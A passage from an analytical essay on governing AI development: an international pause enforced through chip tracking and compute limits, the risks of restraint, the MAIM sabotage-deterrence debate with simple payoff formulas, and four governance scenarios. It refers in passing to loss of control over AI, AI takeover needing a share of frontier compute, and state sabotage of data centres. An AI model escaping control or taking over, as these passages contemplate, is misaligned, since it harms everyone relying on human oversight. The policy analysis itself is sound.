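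| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
| Research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the agreement | Banned |

The ban on large training runs sets the limit at about 1/500 of the compute estimated for Grok 4 and a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make models trained at the limit more capable.

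The limit on unmonitored chips fits these thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10²² operations in about 24 days, but would need more than six years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small cluster could therefore train a modest model without permission, but could not quickly train one large enough to be banned.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips were. New chips are fairly easy to track because a few factories make them, but existing chips are harder. Scher and colleagues propose finding them through a combination of sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity-use data and surprise inspections. They reject monitoring only new chips and waiting for old ones to become a small share of the total, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They also doubt that voluntary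 registration would be enough, since countries would suspect each other of hiding chips.

The AI Futures Project calls chips outside the agreement "dark compute". Smuggling has made this problem worse. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, China had about 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and their owners have practice in concealing them. Hiding 1% of those chips would give a secret project 6,600. By the same arithmetic as before, the project would need about eight years for a training run of Grok 4's size. If better methods cut the necessary compute threefold a year, the project could wait two years and then train an equally capable model in under a year.

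Inspectors also have to learn what the known chips are being used for. At first they would need continuing physical access to tell training from ordinary use and to check that approved training used no new methods. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some inspections. The AI Futures Project suggests preparing equipment that would restrict existing data centres to running finished models. Without such preparation, it says, each country might have to shut down most of its chips temporarily when an agreement began.

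The draft agreement would change who controls the chip supply. Democracies now use export controls against China, but the United States and China would use them together against countries that refused to join. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones, and China would have a say in the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. Someone who values chip control mainly as a defence against autocracy would therefore lose much of what they wanted from it, even if the agreement made loss of control over AI less likely.

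An agreement between the US and China would not be enough for a long pause. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if nobody enforced the rules in other countries. Political doubts are more immediate. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the AI Futures Project's proposal for US–China cooperation to a fairy tale because it requires so many leaders to set aside their own interests.

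### When restraint could backfire

Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow AI down but describes several ways in which using it could do more harm than good.

Most worryingly, restraint could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, just as an aviation authority approves aircraft. Rival countries have no neutral authority that both trust. They might end up with a single joint project, or with one country strong enough to impose the rules on everyone. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the conditions for ending the pause could include an internationally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously. A pause meant to prevent a race among several developers could thus leave only one developer.

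Letting development resume is also difficult for countries that still want to keep secrets. To show that its next model was safe, an American company might have to give an international body details of its best methods. If any of the body's staff passed them to China, secret Chinese projects could use them immediately. The United States could share its methods openly instead, but it would lose its lead in algorithms. It could also refuse to let anyone build better models, but that would make it harder to learn how to build them safely. Carlsmith knows of no complete solution, though better verification tools might help.

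Even a perfectly enforced pause could allow deaths and disasters that safe superintelligence would have prevented. Carlsmith estimates that people now have about a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that civilisation faces perhaps a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. On those figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests one counts. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would easily meet this threshold, but that decades might not. Demanding near-certainty of safety before lifting a pause could therefore be a mistake, because the last small reductions in risk might take a very long time.

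Finally, democracies could give up an advantage they later need. An agreement that pauses everyone avoids this while it lasts. If it breaks down after China has learned American methods or built better chip factories, the race resumes with the democracies in a weaker position.

### Whether chip control would survive a long pause

A pause on AI would not stop other countries from learning to make chips. If demand for better AI chips fell during a pause, Nvidia and TSMC would have less money and less reason to improve their products, so China could catch up more easily. A two-year pause would probably change little, because China would still not have enough memory chips or modern lithography machines, but a ten-year pause could give it time to build most of the supply chain.

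Demand for chips might not fall much during a pause while people kept using existing models. If it did, surplus chips would be cheap and easier to buy and hide. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country that broke the pause agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI, and accepted a greater risk of a sudden breakout.

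Knowledge of algorithms is harder to contain than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Research would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would work on it, with less compute for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

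Scher and colleagues use a similar rate, with the necessary compute falling by two-thirds each year. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast to give the same protection. The table compares this rate with a much slower one that a successful research ban might achieve.

| Years into the pause | Chips equivalent to 16 today, if methods improve threefold a year | If methods improve 30% a year |
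| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 1.2 |

On the faster path, a single chip would exceed the limit within three years, and ordinary computers would eventually exceed it too. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a single chip would exceed it in under two years. On the slower path, a single chip would stay under the limit for a decade. A single discovery could also shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

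This is why their agreement bans some research as well as large training runs. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research, and they would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Carlsmith thinks one government could enforce such a ban fairly well at home. Checking that a rival government is not running a secret research group is much harder. Trying to rule out every such group worldwide would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

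*The Closing Window* (Scher et al., 2026), another MIRI paper, lists developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI in future, including the spread of AI hardware and the end of the supply chain's bottlenecks. These would happen to some extent even without a pause. They are therefore a reason not to rely on an agreement for decades, but also a reason not to postpone one, because governments may need chip control to enforce a pause and it could weaken while they wait.

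Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could use compute controls to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer, but that better algorithms could defeat a pause lasting several decades. The first years would probably also be the most useful for safety research.

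## How the three features affect one another

A pause that governments enforce through the chip supply depends on all three features. Developers who cheat must gain little from whatever compute they can get, there must be few enough developers to watch, and whoever controls the chip factories must cooperate. But a policy that strengthens one of these features often weakens another, so their benefits don't simply add up.

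### Busy chips and later breakthroughs

Using new chips immediately keeps the training overhang small but increases the number of chips available for a later breakthrough, as the dispute over Altman's chip plans showed.

Faster growth in the stock of AI chips could make takeoff faster even if developers keep every chip busy and there is no training overhang. Suppose that in three years somebody finds the method that lets AI take over AI research. By then, the world's stock of AI chips will be about 16 times its present size if it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, but only 3.4 times if it grows 1.5-fold a year. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute speeds up AI-driven research, takeoff would start about three times as fast with the larger stock, which would have 4.6 times as many chips.

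Building more slowly leaves companies with unspent money, which is also a kind of overhang. But if the concern is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, unspent money is much safer than existing chips, because turning money into data centres and chip factories takes years, while owners can switch chips already in use to a new task in an afternoon.

Reducing the number of developers can also create a training overhang. If the five leading American developers had merged at the end of 2025, the combined project could have attempted a training run 3.6 times as large as OpenAI could manage alone, provided it could link the chips. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, that increase is equivalent to nearly five months of ordinary progress, and it would be available as soon as the merger was complete.

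### Keeping chips from a rival

Besides lengthening the American lead, export controls could give China a stronger motive to slow American AI projects by force, because they make it harder to catch up peacefully. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the arguments about whether China would attack these projects. One reason it might not is that it expects to keep up by following American developers or stealing their models. Chip controls weaken that expectation, since a country with few chips can run few copies even of a stolen model. Better security would add to China's motive for force by preventing the theft.

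A lead alarms a rival because of the gap in ability it creates, and that gap can widen while the lead in months stays the same. If AI research sped up tenfold, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. China might tolerate a seven-month lead today but see it as a threat to its survival during takeoff.

Denying chips to China now could also make a later agreement harder to enforce. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list possible side effects of export controls, including pushing Chinese developers to find better algorithms and encouraging China to build its own chip supply chain. Better algorithms would make everyone's existing chips more dangerous, and the United States could not require tracking or locking features on chips from a Chinese supply chain. That gap is small for now because Huawei's output is still tiny compared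 with Nvidia's.

### Fewer developers with more at stake in each

A small number of developers can reach agreement more easily, but each one controls a larger share of the world's frontier AI. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much compute a catastrophe requires.

Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of failing badly, either by losing control of its AI or by abusing it. If a single developer owns all the frontier compute, the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If five developers own equal shares, the risk depends on how much of the compute a catastrophe takes. If a fifth is enough, one failure can cause a catastrophe, and the risk is 23%. If it takes more than half, at least three of the five must fail, and the risk is about 0.1%.

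Overhang affects how many developers can safely exist. When AI is inefficient, a takeover might need most of the world's frontier chips, so dividing those chips among many developers is good protection. As algorithms improve, a smaller share becomes enough, and each additional developer becomes another possible source of disaster. An efficiency overhang could cause this change quickly, without anyone buying more chips.

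### How concentrated chip supply could limit overhang

Because only a few companies supply the chips, governments could slow the growth of compute overhang during a pause. They could hardly do this if hundreds of factories made the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the goods that nuclear exporters control each have between six and 59 manufacturers.

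Belfield proposes to make access to advanced chips conditional on oversight. A government would let a company build up a large cluster only if it accepted risk assessments, security rules and audits. Countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. This differs from today's export controls because a country could earn access by changing its behaviour, so any country that wanted chips would have a reason to join. During a pause, the same system could limit deliveries to the chips needed to run existing models.

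Conditions imposed on chips as they leave the factory do not affect chips that have already left. If governments froze the world's stock of chips at the end of 2026, it would be about 40 million H100-equivalents, or about 100 million if they waited another year and growth continued.

Belfield says the scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a lot or developers learned to train frontier models across scattered sites. Barnett and Scher also worry about existing hardware, but note that rogue groups might find it harder to improve algorithms as the easy ideas run out. They warn that central control of compute carries a major risk of authoritarian rule.

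### Deterrence by sabotage

In the account Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give in *Superintelligence Strategy*, stability comes from every country's AI projects being vulnerable to sabotage rather than from democracies being ahead. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. States that foresee this should hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

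MAIM works only if rivals can detect a bid for dominance in time, can stop it, and can convince the other side that they would. It is both a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they make the arrangement more orderly.

A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how it differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than:

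(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

Here *I* is the cost of striking, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must exceed 102 for a strike to be worthwhile if π is one half, and 910 if π is one tenth. The prospect of retaliation therefore deters both sides from striking. The paper's model of an AGI race has no such retaliation, and waiting does not prevent a disaster, because the rival may go ahead anyway. As a result, a country's threshold for going ahead does not depend on how bad the disaster would be.

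MAIM tries to fill this gap with prevention. If a bid costs *C*, is worth *V* when it succeeds, and fails through sabotage with probability *q*, it is still worth making when:

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *C*

If world dominance is worth 20 times what a bid for it costs, sabotage must work more than 95% of the time to deter the bid. If it is worth 100 times the cost, the required success rate rises to more than 99%. The required rate falls if leaders dislike gambling or fear that sabotage will lead to war.

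### Whether rivals could see the bid

Hendrycks has suggested that running thousands of AIs to do AI research with no people involved should trigger sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this red line comes very late, and that companies approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

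Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because much of the advance lay in its algorithms. A government could also overestimate a rival's progress, and attack it for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud service. Spying that would reveal a rival's progress could also reveal how to copy it, which gives the rival a strong reason to resist being spied on.

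*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that vague red lines can deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. The paper also cites projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice.

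Events in 2026 support the critics on this point. Even METR's researchers inside Anthropic could not measure precisely how much its progress had accelerated, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have worse access. When OpenAI rapidly shifted research compute to running AI for internal coding, satellite images would probably have shown nothing unusual. Ambiguity may deter a government that knows it is close to the line, but here both sides may be unaware that it is close.

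Better visibility could also lead developers to skimp on safety, a finding from race models that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites.

### Whether sabotage would stop it

Frontier AI is hard to protect from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that its data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, that most labs have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. Protecting the data centres, labs and supply chain would take effort that a developer could otherwise spend on getting ahead.

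The critics mostly accept that sabotage would hurt but doubt it would be decisive. A developer whose training run was corrupted could restore an earlier saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it.

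The size of the chip stock supports this doubt. A large stock overhang makes sabotage less effective, since chips doing ordinary work can replace those an attacker destroys. The largest data centre in March 2026 held only 3.4% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI could in principle have lost half its chips in 2025 and kept its research going if it had stopped serving customers.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also argue, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a country that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in the attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because the state would have to spend resources on defence and might choose a less provocative way to develop AI. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow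 a race, but it is much weaker than the claim that no state could win one.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A country that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives the example of the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might think a Chinese warning was a bluff.

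Supporters of MAIM expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand AI. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A state could also start with small attacks on a rival's AI project and increase them gradually, which would show that it was serious while leaving time to negotiate. It would not need to claim responsibility, because repeated breakdowns would discourage the rival even if it didn't know who caused them.

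The most believable attacks are the least effective. States already hack each other, so a threat of cyberattack is credible, but developers can recover from one. Missiles would do more lasting damage, but few leaders would want to fire them at a nuclear power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable.

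Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole argument, starting with a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three happening. The result is sensitive to these guesses, since raising all three by ten percentage points gives 39% and lowering them by ten gives 15%.

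### Dispersed chips and sudden jumps

According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM is stable only if states can detect and stop a dangerous project within what they call the breakout time, the time its owner needs to finish it. A large overhang shortens the breakout time, having many developers slows detection, and scattered chips make both detection and sabotage harder.

In Gan's takeoff scenario, half the gains come in the last three of 18 months. A rival that needed four months to notice, decide and attack would have to start by month 14, before half the gains had come, and waiting for clearer evidence would make the attack too late. If takeoff lasted only a day, as Forethought fears it could if Plan A collapsed in 2040, no government could respond in time. A state that feared such a jump could also attack early on weak evidence.

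MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at making or amassing advanced chips. Both are easier to detect than a change in how a company does research. Barnett and Scher suggest banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and dismantling some data centres to lengthen the breakout time. These measures depend on a concentrated chip supply and would mean losing some of the ordinary benefits of AI.

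MAIM also conflicts with the usual advice on security. Under MAIM, a lab's defences should keep out terrorists but let rival governments in, which is very hard to do. But someone who wants chip controls to preserve a democratic lead needs labs that even China cannot penetrate. Anthropic's new restricted clusters serve that aim and would make MAIM harder to sustain.

Some researchers at RAND, an American research institute, would rather reduce the incentive to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces in the Cold War. If an attack would achieve little, a rival has less reason to launch one. But resilience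 would also protect a reckless AI project from anyone trying to stop it, so it does more to prevent war than to prevent loss of control over AI.

### Four ways to combine the features

Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies and little regulation. In the "US National Project", the US government takes charge and races to build superintelligence. "Threat of Sabotage" is a world like the one MAIM describes. "Off Switch and Halt" involves building the capacity to stop AI development everywhere and then using it. The ratings in the table are theirs, but the columns on the three features are inferred from their descriptions. Lock-in means a lasting harmful order, such as a permanent dictatorship.

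| Scenario | Compute | Frontier developers | Chip supply | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light-Touch | Grows fast and stays busy | Several companies | Partial export controls | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | Grows fast, pooled in one project | One American project and its foreign rivals | Democracies deny chips to rivals | High | Low | High | High |
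| Threat of Sabotage | May pile up while research is slow | A few, in rival countries | Exposed to attack | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Piles up unless governments limit chips | None beyond the agreed limit | Under joint monitoring | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Moving from Light-Touch to a national project lowers the risk of misuse, because fewer people have access to the most powerful models. It raises the risk of war, because other countries would see the project as a bid for dominance, and the risk of lock-in, because one government would control the result. The risk of losing control stays high because the project is still racing. A national project has the tightest chip control and the fewest developers, yet two of the four risks are higher than under Light-Touch.

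Threat of Sabotage lowers the risks of misuse and loss of control by slowing development, but raises the risk of war. The low rating for misuse risk assumes that labs keep out criminals but not foreign spies. If chips keep accumulating, the arrangement becomes more dangerous over time, because a country that escapes its rivals' notice has more compute to use.

Barnett and Scher favour a halt, which they rate as lowering the risks of loss of control, misuse and war but leaving the risk of lock-in at medium, because somebody has to control the chips. This rating assumes that the halt lasts. If it collapsed after years of chip production, the world could return to a race with a much larger overhang. Their ratings also reflect a belief that aligning superintelligence is very hard. Someone who thought it fairly easy would rate the risk of loss of control lower for every scenario and choose between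 scenarios mainly by the risks of misuse, war and lock-in.

The scenarios can also follow one another. Barnett and Scher think a national project could make a later halt simpler, since fewer developers would have to stop. But the officials running the project would first have to admit that it was too dangerous, and then give up the power it had brought them.
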